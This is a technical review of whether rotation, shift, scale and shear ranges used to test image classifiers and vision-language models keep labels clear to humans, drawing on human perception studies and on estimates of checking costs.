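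| Images | Wrong answers found | Valid | Label also preserved | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| SVHN | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

On SVHN, a tester who trusted the original labels would have reported 95 mistakes, but people confirmed four of them. Maryam and colleagues counted an image as valid only if both people who viewed it judged it valid, so the true number of mistakes is probably somewhat higher, though most of the 95 were still not clear mistakes.

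Newer methods are better at keeping the label clear to people. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) steers a diffusion model separately for each image. Viewers judged that 79% of its ImageNet images kept their label, against 29% and 46% for two rival methods. Only 20 people gave usable answers, and their agreement was modest, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) limits how far a generator's internal code can stray. Two assessors accepted 44% of MNIST images (11 of 25) without the limit and 80% with a moderate limit.

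### Which of these changes are geometric

Of the studies that asked people, only the one by Naderi and colleagues tested geometric changes, so the human evidence from these studies on rotation, shift and scale is limited to 200 altered digits. Riccio and Tonella's five generators alter pixels, outlines or an image generator's internal values. Maryam and colleagues, Weissl and colleagues and *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* all use image generators. Brown and colleagues' contest would allow any change, and its warm-up round includes the rotation-and-shift attack of Engstrom and colleagues.

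The percentages from the generators shouldn't be applied to rotations, because Sinvad can redraw a 5 as a 1 and rotation can't. Rotation can change the label in other ways, such as by turning a 6 into a 9, and a large shift is more likely to leave an image with no label than with a new one. The two questions, whether the image still shows any class and whether it is the same class, still apply.

### What checking each image costs

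An attack finds different weak points in different models, so people must judge a new set of images for each model. With three judges per image, the minimum in the contest rules, 10,000 MNIST digits require 30,000 judgements, and a comparison of 13 models requires 390,000. Hu and colleagues collected 80,000 judgements for eight changes to ImageNet photographs and could then test every model against the same ranges.

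Testers can reduce the amount of human checking by including only the images that the model gets wrong. For a model that is wrong on 2% of the digits, that means 200 images and 600 answers, and these numbers fall as models improve. But this method misses any image whose true label has changed if the model still gives the old one.

A single round of checking can also make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose an attack returns a 7 rotated so far that people reject it. The tester removes the image from the count, but a smaller rotation might have fooled the model and left the 7 readable. A fair test would let the attack try again until people accept an image or the attack runs out of settings. Brown and colleagues expect attackers to upload a similar image when the judges reject one, but they limit each team to ten attacks a day because people have to look at them all.

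Results are also hard to compare because they depend on how the question is worded. Naderi and colleagues let people pick from ten digits, whereas the two assessors in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* knew the original class and only had to say whether the image was a valid example of it. A person who would have called a distorted 5 a 3 may well answer yes when asked if it is a 5, so the 98% in one study and the 80% in the other don't measure the same thing. The contest partly addresses this by requiring every new classifier to first withstand all the adversarial images that earlier attackers submitted, so all entrants face at least one common set.

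The most serious drawback of human checking arises in training. A network that learns from adversarial images needs a new one for every training image in every pass, which on MNIST means 60,000 images a pass, more than people can check. When Naderi and colleagues trained a network on their own attack, they used the altered images without human checks. Training raised accuracy on images with random factors between 0.6 and 1 from 65% to 94%, but the only safeguards on the labels during training were the range of the factors and the second network.

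### Automatic checkers

If a program could stand in for the judges, most of these costs would disappear. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, finds both automatic and manual checks in recent studies. Riccio and Tonella compared two automatic checkers, DAIV and SelfOracle, with their human assessors. Both work in the same way:

1. Train a network on the classifier's own training images to compress each image and rebuild it.
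2. Let it rebuild the new image, and measure how far the copy differs from the input.
3. Reject the image if it rebuilds too poorly, since it is then probably unlike anything in the training data.

The checkers agreed with people on 78% of the images on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. On MNIST, however, neither checker caught any of the 19 images that people rejected. Each also rejected at least 60 of the 75 readable digits from DeepXplore, mainly because the background was no longer completely black. On ImageNet, both accepted every image, so their 87% agreement there only reflects how few images people had rejected.

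Neither checker checks the label. A 5 that has become a neat 1 passes because it resembles the training data, which is why Maryam and colleagues relied on people alone. Geometric attacks probably add a further problem, because MNIST's training digits are all centred and a checker trained on them may reject a shifted digit that anyone can read. A checker that also judged the label would have to recognise the digit, so it would be another classifier with its own errors.

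Another automatic score, FID (Fréchet inception distance), compares two whole collections of images. Weissl and colleagues found that it followed human ratings of realism closely, with a correlation of 0.82. It is therefore useful for choosing a generator's settings, but it can't show whether a particular image kept its label. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored the naturalness of images with LPIPS, an image-similarity metric, instead of asking people. One of the paper's four generators, DeepHunter, uses geometric changes, and image-similarity metrics are poorly suited to assessing those.

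Gilmer and colleagues suggest a compromise that needs no human judge during the test. Researchers would agree on several families of changes that preserve the content, keep at least one family out of training, and test the classifier on it. This shows whether a defence works against changes it was not trained on. But a family such as "rotations" preserves the content only up to some angle, so they would still have to choose a range.

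## Whether one range suits every class, image and question

A single set of limits on rotation, shift and scale is fair for a whole dataset only if every image's true label stays clear to humans anywhere within those limits, including when several changes reach their limits together.

### Sixes and nines

Geometry alone puts a ceiling on rotation for some classes. Suppose a handwritten 9 has exactly the shape of an upside-down 6. If an attack turns the 6 by 90 degrees clockwise and the 9 by 90 degrees anticlockwise, it produces the same image twice. The labelling oracle gives that image one answer, so at least one of the two digits has lost its label. More generally, if an attack may turn 6s by up to a degrees either way and 9s by up to b degrees, both ranges can be valid only if

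$$
a + b < 180^\circ
$$

A single limit for both classes must be below 90 degrees. People probably start to hesitate well before that, but the usual limit of 30 degrees leaves a wide margin.

The safe range of rotation is different for other digits. A round 0 reads as a 0 at any angle. An 8 still reads as an 8 after a half-turn, but a quarter-turn makes it look like an infinity sign and makes a 1 look like a dash. A range wide enough to test 0s thoroughly would be too wide for most other digits.

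In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test from six characters that still read as characters upside down. To find the right answer for an upside-down string, they reversed the order and replaced each character with the one it becomes upside down, so 68 becomes 89. Six of the nine vision-language models they tested read more than 94% of the upside-down strings correctly. If they had kept the original strings as the right answers, they would have marked most of these correct readings wrong. The exceptions are strings that look the same upside down.

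Photographs of objects rarely take on a second meaning when turned upside down, as 6s and 9s do. Wang and colleagues also searched the web for pictures that show something different after a half-turn, such as trick drawings and direction icons. Two annotators reviewed each candidate the team kept, and only 68 pictures had a stable second reading. A photograph without a second reading avoids this ambiguity, though people may still fail to recognise the object upside down.

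Mirroring also leaves most photographs recognizable but makes many digits unclear. It lies far outside Barbany Mayor's box, although the same matrix produces it when rotation and shear are both 180 degrees. When Barbany Mayor added mirrored digits to the MNIST training data, the network's accuracy against the worst of ten random rotations and shifts was 14%, compared with 27% for a network trained without them. Barbany Mayor's explanation is that mirrored digits don't resemble the images in the attack. The labels may also have contributed, since a mirrored 0 or 8 is still clear but a mirrored 3 or 7 is not.

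### What lies in the corners of the box

Even for one digit, limits that are harmless separately can do damage together. Barbany Mayor does not work through any case with all six parameters at their limits, so the figures below are this report's own calculation, based on the printed matrix and limits. Positions are measured in pixels from the centre of the frame.

Take the corner where rotation is 30 degrees, shear is 20 degrees and both scales are 1.4. An upright stroke then leans at 50 degrees, as noted earlier, and a horizontal one at 30. A vertical stroke 20 pixels tall ends at (0, 10), and a horizontal stroke 20 pixels wide ends at (10, 0). The transformation moves these ends as follows:

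$$
(0, 10) \to (-14\sin 50^\circ,\ 14\cos 50^\circ) = (-10.7,\ 9.0)
$$

$$
(10, 0) \to (14\cos 30^\circ,\ 14\sin 30^\circ) = (12.1,\ 7.0)
$$

The frame ends 14 pixels from the centre on each side. A shift of 3 pixels moves the end of the vertical stroke to at most 13.7 pixels from the centre, so a plain 1 stays in view. The same shift moves the end of the horizontal stroke to 15.1 pixels, so the frame cuts it off. Diagonal reach matters more, because a stroke that extends to the corner (10, −10) of the digit's 20-pixel box ends at (22.8, −2.0), almost 9 pixels outside the frame before any shift.

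Without rotation or shear, the same enlargement and a 3-pixel shift cut off 3/28, or 11%, of the width of a digit that was originally 20 pixels wide.

These results also depend on the order of the steps. The printed matrix scales the image, shears it, rotates it and then shifts it. The text of the same paper describes a different order: shift, shear, scale, rotate. The limits are identical, but the two orders produce different images:

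| Quantity at the limits | Printed matrix | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal shift of 3 pixels, then or after enlargement by 1.4 | 3 px | 4.2 px |
| Furthest that the image's centre can move sideways | 3 px | 6.9 px |
| Lean of an upright stroke, both scales equal | 50° | 50° |
| Lean of an upright stroke, horizontal scale 1.4 and vertical scale 0.6 | 50° | 70° |

In the second order, enlargement multiplies the shift, and rotation and shear can turn part of a vertical shift into a horizontal one. Unequal scales also exaggerate the shear by stretching a slanted stroke sideways and squashing its height. A stroke leaning at 70 degrees looks more like a dash than a 1. Anyone who copies the published limits therefore also has to copy the order of the steps.

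Random inspection will almost never find the corners, since only one draw in a million lands in the outermost tenth of all six ranges at once. Less extreme combinations are much more common. In about one draw in ten, at least four of the six parameters lie in the outer third of their ranges, so an attack that tries 100 random settings per digit will try about ten such combinations on each one.

This may have affected Barbany Mayor's results for the full six-parameter box. A network trained against the worst of ten random settings labelled 97% of unchanged MNIST digits correctly, but its accuracy fell to 76% against ten random settings and to 40% against 100. A network trained the same way on rotations and shifts alone was 97% accurate against ten random settings. The larger box is harder to learn, but some of the digits in it may also be unreadable, and the accuracies don't show how much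 each factor contributed to the drop.

### Keeping the whole image in view

Losing part of the picture is the easiest kind of damage to prevent. Engstrom and colleagues did so by placing photographs on a larger black canvas, as described earlier, and they trained new networks on the padded images. These are the accuracies of the standard networks, in percent:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, usual frame | CIFAR-10, padded | ImageNet, usual frame | ImageNet, padded |
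|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.62 | 91.81 | 75.96 | 73.60 |
| One random setting | 60.93 | 70.23 | 63.39 | 46.59 |
| Worst shift | 66.17 | 83.38 | 60.42 | 28.03 |
| Worst rotation | 24.71 | 12.44 | 44.98 | 23.81 |
| Worst combination | 2.80 | 6.55 | 31.42 | 15.38 |

On CIFAR-10, padding raised accuracy under the worst shift by 17 points, so lost content may have caused some of the errors. But for a network trained without random cropping, accuracy rose only from 46% to 48%. On ImageNet, every attack did more harm to the network trained on padded images. The networks were trained separately, so the differences between them don't isolate the effect of cropping.

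The networks' low accuracy on padded photographs doesn't show whether people can still recognize the objects. Padding keeps the object in the frame, but people might still struggle with a 32-pixel bird that rotation has tilted and blurred, and nobody tested this. The experiment also has no results for MNIST, although digits are the images whose labels rotation is most likely to change. Nor does it show that labels stay clear in a range that allows enlargement by a factor of 1.4, where the usual frame does cut off content.

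A range is fully specified only if it also includes how the program fills the empty corners. Engstrom and colleagues tried filling them with a mirror image of the nearby picture instead of black. Under grid search, a CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated and shifted images with black filling scored 60% with black filling and 41% with mirrored filling. A network trained with mirrored filling scored 54% with mirrored filling and 41% with black. Black corners probably don't confuse people, but a reflection can add a second wheel or head near the edge.

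### Thirty degrees and the question asked

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question, and the correct answer takes the place of the label. The same rotation can then be valid for one question and invalid for another. Suppose a cup is 10 pixels to the right of a plate and 30 pixels above it. After a 30-degree rotation, its horizontal position relative to the plate is

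$$
u' = 10\cos 30^\circ - 30\sin 30^\circ = -6.3
$$

The cup is now on the left. The answer to "What colour is the cup?" stays the same, but the answer to "Is the cup to the right of the plate?" changes unless the viewer mentally straightens the picture first.

Rotating an image by 30 degrees in one direction or the other swaps the left-right order of any two objects whose connecting line is within 30 degrees of vertical. If all directions were equally common, this would affect a third of pairs. The real share is probably smaller, since people mostly ask about left and right when objects are side by side.

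*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* rotated photographs by 30 degrees in each direction and asked models the same questions about them, taken from NaturalBench, a collection of seemingly simple questions about natural images. The five open models tested changed their answers at one or both angles for 14% to 30% of the images. On a smaller set of 560 images, GPT-4o did so for 15% and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 16%. Both of these models have since been superseded.

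The paper first describes these rotations as preserving meaning, but later notes that NaturalBench has questions whose answers depend on orientation, such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" The researchers therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, pick out such questions, and then rotated the images through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed much more often, but many of the other answers changed too.

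The sorting was imperfect. One question in the orientation-dependent group asks whether a mural shows a woman with her right arm outstretched, but rotating the image doesn't change the answer. The instructions also gave 90, 180 and 270 degrees as examples of rotation, so the answer to a question in this group may not change at the usual limit of 30 degrees. For example, a turtle that faces left will face right after a half-turn, but it still faces roughly left after 30 degrees.

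A breakdown by type of question is more informative. On another benchmark, SEED-Bench, rotation by 30 degrees changed the answer for 18% of the images with questions about location and 16% of those with questions about spatial relations. The figure was 19% for both counting objects and reading text. Rotation can't change the number of objects or the text on a sign, so many of the changed answers must be the model's mistakes.

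*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) rotated SEED-Bench images by the same two angles. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, changed its answer for 12.2% of the rotated copies, and 16.6% of the images had at least one changed answer. For Gemma-3, another family of open models, the share of images with at least one changed answer was 23.4% for the 4-billion-parameter version and 34.1% for the 12-billion one.

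In the main text, Wani and colleagues treat all of these changes as instability in the model, reasoning that the meaning stays the same. In an appendix, they acknowledge that spatial questions are "a partial exception" and leave a breakdown by question type to future work. As a check, they applied changes that can't move anything to 100 images from a different dataset. Blur changed 8.0% of the answers and JPEG compression 7.4%, while brightness and contrast changed at most 1.8%. This shows that a model can change its answer when the truth has not changed, but the answers that changed under rotation may have changed for a different reason.

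Their published counts limit how much the exception can matter. If rotation changes the true answer and the model answers correctly both times, a scorer using the old answer key records a change from right to wrong. For Qwen3-VL-2B, 390 of 6,986 rotated copies (5.6%) changed this way, so at most 5.6% could be correct answers that the scorer counted as errors. That is less than half of the 12.2% of copies whose answers changed.

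Mirroring creates a bigger problem because it swaps left and right for every pair of objects that are not exactly one above the other. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) flipped the images of MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, and kept the questions fixed. Average accuracy across nine models fell by 6.9 points with mirroring and by 10.3 points with vertical flipping. They recommend that benchmarks penalise models that are sensitive to such simple changes. That is reasonable for "What colour is the car?", but mirroring can change the correct answer to "Is the car on the left?", so the benchmark would penalise a model for answering correctly about the mirrored image.

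*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) treats the same behaviour as correct for left–right questions. It describes answers that reverse when the image is actually mirrored as consistent with the geometry, so a model that keeps its old answer has failed.

The question can matter even when the images stay the same. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* showed models pairs of pictures in which the second was rotated by a quarter-turn or half-turn. All six models chose the main object correctly from seven options, such as dog and guitar, at least 94% of the time, even on sketches. When asked whether rotating the first picture could give the second, Qwen3-VL-8B did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.2, a newer model, scored 99.5% on photographs and 92% on sketches. The naming scores may overstate robustness to rotation, because the models could also see the upright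 picture.

### Limits by class, by image or by combination

Researchers who want to use the same limits for every class can tighten them until they suit the class whose true label becomes unclear first, but this weakens the test for the other classes. A 30-degree limit chosen for 6s and 9s covers only a small part of the rotations at which people can still recognize a 0.

Separate limits for each class avoid this, and a tester can apply them easily because the test images already have labels. But they make the results for different classes hard to compare. A network may look worse on 0s than on 6s only because the attack is allowed to turn the 0s further. ImageNet would need a thousand sets of limits. Images also vary within a class. After a 30-degree rotation, an upright 1 leans at 30 degrees, but a 1 written with a 20-degree slant in the same direction leans at 50.

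Limits for each image can take account of such differences. On MNIST, a program can measure how far the ink extends on either side of the centre. If it extends w pixels and the horizontal scale is s_u, then without rotation or shear the whole digit stays in the frame as long as

$$
|\delta_u| \le \min(3,\ 14 - s_u w)
$$

For a digit with w = 10, this allows a shift of 3 pixels at a scale of 1.1, 2 pixels at 1.2 and none at 1.4. A narrow 1 with w = 2 can still shift by 3 pixels at every scale in the box. The rule is easy to compute and needs no volunteers, but it only prevents cropping. Applying it to photographs would also require an outline of the object.

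The third remedy is to constrain the parameters jointly, so that a large change in one leaves less room for the others. A simple version replaces the box with an ellipsoid:

$$
\left(\frac{\delta_u}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\delta_v}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\theta}{30^\circ}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\varphi}{20^\circ}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_u - 1}{0.4}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{s_v - 1}{0.4}\right)^2 \le 1
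$$

Each parameter can now reach its old limit only if the other five leave the image unchanged. If all six change in equal proportion, each can reach only 41% of its limit, which allows a rotation of 12 degrees, a shear of 8 degrees, shifts of 1.2 pixels and scales of 0.84 or 1.16. The ellipsoid excludes the corners of the box and keeps about 8% of its volume, so a random attack would have to draw about 12 settings from the box for every one it could use. The evolution strategy that Barbany Mayor proposed could search the ellipsoid directly.

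A joint constraint also requires guessing the shape of the allowed region and how many pixels of shift should count as one degree of rotation. Still, it looks like the most useful first step for the published MNIST box. A rotation of 30 degrees is far from the point where 6s and 9s become hard to tell apart, but transformations at the corners of the box cut off strokes and tilt them by 50 degrees or more.

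None of these remedies is enough for questions about left and right, because even a small rotation can reverse the answer when one object is almost directly above another. A tester has to omit such questions or work out the new answer from the geometry, as Wang and colleagues did for their upside-down strings.

### A test that would choose between them

A recognition experiment could show which remedy MNIST needs. It would use five digits from each class, each in 77 versions: one unchanged, 12 with a single parameter at either of its limits, and 64 at the corners, where every parameter is at a limit. Five viewers would judge each of the 3,850 images, giving 19,250 answers, about a quarter of what Hu and colleagues collected on ImageNet. Viewers would follow the same rules as in the rotation experiment outlined earlier.

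The right kind of limit depends on which images people misread. If they read the corner images of every class as well as the unchanged ones, the single box is good enough for these digits. If they read images with a single change well but misread the corner images in most classes, the parameters need a joint constraint. If they misread images in only a few classes, the limits should be set by class. If some digits become unreadable while others of the same class stay readable at the same setting, each image needs its own limits.

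For visual question answering, one group of people would answer each question about the upright picture, and another would answer it about the rotated one. A change in the model's answer would count as an error only where the two groups agree. The results should also report questions about location separately, because a single flip rate doesn't distinguish models that misread the rotated picture from models that read it correctly and change their answers accordingly.

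## How far human tests can verify a range

A human test can't practically cover every image at every setting in a range, so a tester shows a few people some images at some settings and generalises from their answers. How far the result generalises depends on how long those people looked, which answers they could give, and how many of them had to agree.

### A glance or a long look

Rotated objects take people longer to recognise, so a time limit affects them more than upright ones. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues measured this in the 2025 version of *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered pictures of 51 kinds of object from three-dimensional models, some upright and some in unusual poses, mostly rotated in depth. They chose the poses with a neural network, EfficientNet, which recognised 51 of the rotated pictures and failed on the other 45.

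Each of 24 observers saw 49 pictures and chose between two names for each. Twelve observers saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed immediately by a noise pattern. They then repeated the test without a time limit and took 2 seconds per picture on average.

| Viewing time | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
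| No limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |

With a time limit of 150 milliseconds, people did as well on upright objects as they did with no limit, but ten points worse on rotated ones. A test with a similar limit, such as the 200 milliseconds that Hu and colleagues used, would therefore probably give a narrower range for rotation than a test with no limit.

A test with no time limit is the right one for judging whether an attack is fair, because a digit that takes a second to read still has its label. A brief test is still useful as a stricter check. If people can name an image after a glance, its label is clear, but if they can't, they may only have needed more time. Brief viewing can therefore confirm that a range keeps labels clear, but it can't show that the range is too wide, except in tasks such as driving, where people may have only a glance.

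The 98.9% result does not cover the attack ranges for MNIST or CIFAR-10. The pictures were large and had no background, and the observers had already seen each one briefly, though Ollikka and colleagues expect this earlier look had a negligible effect. In many of the pictures that people found hard under time pressure, the object's long axis pointed at the viewer, which rotation in the image plane can't cause. But a jellyfish and a parachute were also hard, and they had only been rotated in the plane.

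Viewing time also changes how people compare with models. The five image classifiers in the study averaged 67.1% on rotated objects, which was close to the score of people who saw each image for 40 milliseconds and far below that of people with unlimited time. Vision-language models of the time scored from 45.8% (Claude 3 Opus) to 97.7% (Gemini 1.5 Flash), and the best did about as well as people with unlimited time.

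Tests of newer models have mostly measured how well they judge the rotation itself. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models scored 84.2% at telling whether an object had rotated. On two tasks about how far it had rotated, they scored 37.1% and 39.2%, while people scored 93.3% and 88.9% and guessing gives 33.3%. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* tested whether models could tell if two images showed the same character when one image was rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. GPT-5.2 recognised 53% of the matching pairs in a printed alphabet and 70% in handwritten scripts.

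These scores don't show that the models would misname a rotated object. In people, naming an object and judging its orientation are separate abilities. *Interpreting the orientation of objects* (Harris, 2024) reviews cases of patients with brain damage who recognise an upside-down penguin but can't tell that it is upside down.

### Slow answers and wrong answers

Psychologists have studied rotated pictures for decades, but often by measuring how quickly people answer. In *The time to name disoriented natural objects* (Jolicoeur, 1985), 16 students named drawings shown at six angles as quickly as they could. On first viewing, they took 129 milliseconds longer to name upside-down drawings than upright ones. Their error rate stayed between 3% and 5% and showed no trend with angle.

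Harris, Dux and colleagues (2008), in *Orientation Sensitivity at Different Stages of Object Processing*, found the same pattern with photographs. Naming time rose by 0.67 milliseconds per degree of rotation, or about 121 milliseconds for a half-turn, while accuracy stayed between 84% and 92% and showed no effect of angle.

The experiment closest to MNIST is in *Decisions about identity and orientation of rotated letters and digits* (Corballis, Zbrodoff and colleagues, 1978). Eight students named the characters G, J, R, 2, 5 and 7 at six angles, in normal and mirrored form. No student made more than three errors in 144 trials, and the angle had no significant effect on how fast they named the normal characters. These results are encouraging for rotated digits, but the characters were printed, the students knew all six in advance, and the set contained no 6 or 9.

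Time and accuracy come apart because people who can keep looking use the extra time to get the answer right. When the display is short, they make mistakes instead. Jolicoeur describes an earlier experiment with Landau in which people saw single characters briefly, followed by a masking pattern, and errors rose in a straight line with the angle. Lawson and Jolicoeur also used short displays, of at most 250 milliseconds. These are their averages for 126 line drawings:

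| Rotation | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display time needed (ms) | 83 | 87 | 105 | 103 | 117 | 111 | 109 |
| Not identified even at 250 ms | 1.1% | 2.9% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 4.2% |

A slower answer may not mean slower recognition. *An analysis of visual masking, with a defense of ‘Stopped Processing’* suggests that people may identify a tilted object first and then spend time checking its orientation. Lawson and Jolicoeur's results suggest this isn't the whole explanation, since their participants had unlimited time to answer but still needed to see tilted drawings for longer. Either way, a delay of a tenth of a second isn't evidence that the true label has become unclear to humans.

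Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, had trouble finding human data on how clear a label remains after various image changes. They note that many perception experiments are unsuitable because they report response time, not accuracy. For rotation, they relied on two studies from the 1980s, one of pattern recognition by pigeons and humans and one of how mental rotation develops. They found no separate data for shear, so they reused the rotation data.

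### What people are allowed to answer

Someone who can't read an image may still guess correctly, and this is more likely when there are fewer choices. If people recognise a share r of the images and guess at random among m answers for the rest, their measured accuracy is

$$
a = r + \frac{1-r}{m}
$$

If one image in five is unreadable and people guess at random on those, accuracy will be 90% with two choices and 82% with ten. In the two-choice test, people will label half of the unreadable images correctly by chance. By the same calculation, the 88.4% that Ollikka and colleagues measured at 150 milliseconds corresponds to recognising 77% of the rotated objects, and the 69.8% at 40 milliseconds to recognising 40%. These figures are rough because the wrong name was one of EfficientNet's plausible predictions, so guesses may not have been random.

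Giving people a list of possible answers can also help them recognize the object. Ollikka and colleagues point out that someone who failed to identify a rotated stretcher could reconsider after seeing the choices "stretcher" and "matchstick". A classifier's user has only the picture, without a list of choices.

Lawson and Jolicoeur also let people answer "no idea", which made up 69% of the 10,784 unsuccessful answers. In a two-choice test, about half of the "no idea" answers would have counted as correct by chance. Finding images that have lost their label without gaining another therefore requires a "no clear answer" option.

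Cautious people will choose this option sooner than confident ones. A tester can limit this problem by also asking anyone who chooses it for a best guess. If those guesses match the original digit far more often than one time in ten, the image still carries information about its label, even if the label is no longer clear.

The list of names also affects how hard the task is. In Lawson and Jolicoeur's experiment, people gave 135 wrong names for the sheep, most often "cow", but only three for the clock. Rotation tended to impair recognition more for objects that people confused more often with others. A human test should therefore offer the same labels as the classifier's task, which is easy with ten digits but impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

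Researchers usually shorten the list of labels people choose from. For example, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) had 25 online participants classify computer-generated images using 12 categories. Answers from a short list can show that people still see a dog, but if the original label was one of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds, they don't show that the breed is still clear.

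### How many people must agree

Different people stop recognising a rotated image at different angles. As a 7 tilts, the share of people who call it a 7 may fall from nearly everyone to half, and the tester has to decide where in between the label stops being clear. Tramèr and colleagues required more than 70% agreement before accepting a new label, but nothing about human vision makes that threshold better than 60% or 90%.

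Small panels make the cut-off less exact than it looks. The table gives the probability that an image passes with five viewers, if each answers independently:

| Share of all people who see the original label | At least 3 of 5 agree | At least 4 of 5 agree | All 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 91.9% | 59.0% |
| 70% | 83.7% | 52.8% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 18.8% | 3.1% |

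If three people in ten misread an image, it has a better than even chance of passing a test in which four of five viewers must agree on the label. A tester would need about 80 viewers per image to estimate the share who misread it to within ten percentage points.

A majority rule, with every rejected image sent to a second panel, is better than requiring unanimity because people sometimes mislabel clear images. Even with unlimited time, Ollikka and colleagues' observers got 2% of the upright objects wrong, probably by pressing the wrong key or misunderstanding a name. At that rate, a panel of five would fail to agree unanimously on about one clear image in ten.

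Graded labels avoid the cut-off. A normal training label puts all the probability on one class. Siedel and colleagues lowered that probability as the transformation got stronger, using average human accuracy at each strength where they had it. They also tried simple curves, such as

$$
\text{label confidence} = 1 - 0.3\,\phi^2
$$

where φ is the strength of the change as a fraction of its maximum. The confidence is 0.925 at half strength and 0.7 at full strength.

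With a varied mix of transformations, the human-based labels made little difference to training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with them reached 96.55% accuracy, against 96.62% with ordinary labels. A network can learn equally well from slightly wrong labels, so this result doesn't show whether the curves describe people correctly. A more serious limitation, which Siedel and colleagues acknowledge, is that they lowered the confidence equally for every image and class, so the same rotation would make a 0 as uncertain as a 6.

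Graded labels could be more useful in scoring a test. If three of five viewers call a rotated digit a 7 and two call it a 1, a classifier that answers 1 could lose 0.6 of a point instead of a whole point. A mistake on an ambiguous image would count for less than one on a clear image, and nobody would have to declare the image valid or invalid. But the tester would need votes on every image scored, which brings back the work of human checking.

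### What 300 clean checks prove

Suppose a tester draws a random MNIST digit and a random setting from the grid of Engstrom and colleagues, asks a panel whether the original label is still clear, and does this 300 times without finding a failure. If a share q of all combinations of digit and setting were invalid, the probability of 300 clean checks would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. The largest q that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is given by

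$$
(1-q)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.01
$$

So at most about 1% of the combinations are invalid. An attack that chose settings at random would rarely use one, but this attack can try all 775 settings on each digit, and an average of nearly eight per digit could be invalid.

The effect on a robustness score depends on how the unreadable combinations are distributed among the digits. One per cent of the 7.75 million combinations is 77,500. These could all come from 100 digits that are unreadable at every setting, in which case 1% of the test images are unfair. They could also be spread over all 10,000 digits, at seven or eight each, and then the attack could find an unfair version of every digit. The 300 checks can't distinguish between these cases.

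More random checks help only slowly. About 2,320 checks that found no invalid settings would put the average below one invalid setting per digit, but most digits could still have one. If only one of the 7.75 million combinations were invalid, the tester would have to check 95% of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Five viewers checking all 10,000 × 775 images would make 38.75 million judgements. At 2 seconds each, the time observers needed in Ollikka and colleagues' study, that is about 21,500 hours, or 11 years of full-time work for one person. Each judgement would probably take longer here, because the viewers would choose among ten digits rather than between two names.

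A better plan is to sample digits instead of combinations. The tester draws 300 digits at random, checks each one at all 775 settings, and counts a digit as a failure if any setting makes its label unclear. If none fails, at most about 1% of all digits have an invalid setting on the grid, so invalid images can change the attack's score by no more than about one percentage point. The test requires 1.16 million judgements, or about 646 hours.

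### Cheaper designs and what they assume

The hours below assume five viewers per image and 2 seconds per judgement:

| Images checked | Judgements | Hours | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random combinations | 1,500 | 0.8 | At most 1% of combinations are invalid |
| 300 digits at the 8 corners | 12,000 | 6.7 | At most 1% of digits fail at a corner |
| The attack's choice for each of 10,000 digits | 50,000 | 28 | This attack was fair to this model |
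| 300 digits at all 775 settings | 1,162,500 | 646 | At most 1% of digits fail on the grid |
| 10,000 digits at all 775 settings | 38,750,000 | 21,528 | No digit fails on the grid |

Testing only the eight corners of the range takes about a hundredth of the work of testing the full grid on the same digits. Testing the corners is enough only if a digit that people can read at every corner is also readable everywhere between them.

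For shifts, that assumption is very plausible. At any fixed angle, moving a digit further in one direction can push more of it out of the frame but can't bring any back. So people should be able to read a digit after a 1.5-pixel shift if they can read it after a 3-pixel shift in the same direction.

Rotation removes much less of a digit, so the assumption has to rest on how people see. The simplest version is that recognition falls steadily as the angle grows. Jolicoeur and Landau's finding that errors rose in a straight line supports this. The general trend in Lawson and Jolicoeur's data also supports it up to 120 degrees, but their data contradict it beyond that angle. People failed to identify 8.7% of the drawings at 120 degrees but only 4.2% at 180. The effect also varied between objects. On average, people needed 109 milliseconds more to recognise a barn at large angles than near upright,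 but 32 milliseconds less to recognise a blouse.

*Mental rotation and perceptual uprightness* (Hock and Tromley, 1978) found that some letters look upright over a wide range of tilts and others only over a narrow one. Response times rose linearly with the angle of tilt only for the narrow-range letters. A steady decline in performance with angle therefore describes some characters poorly, even where the decline never reverses.

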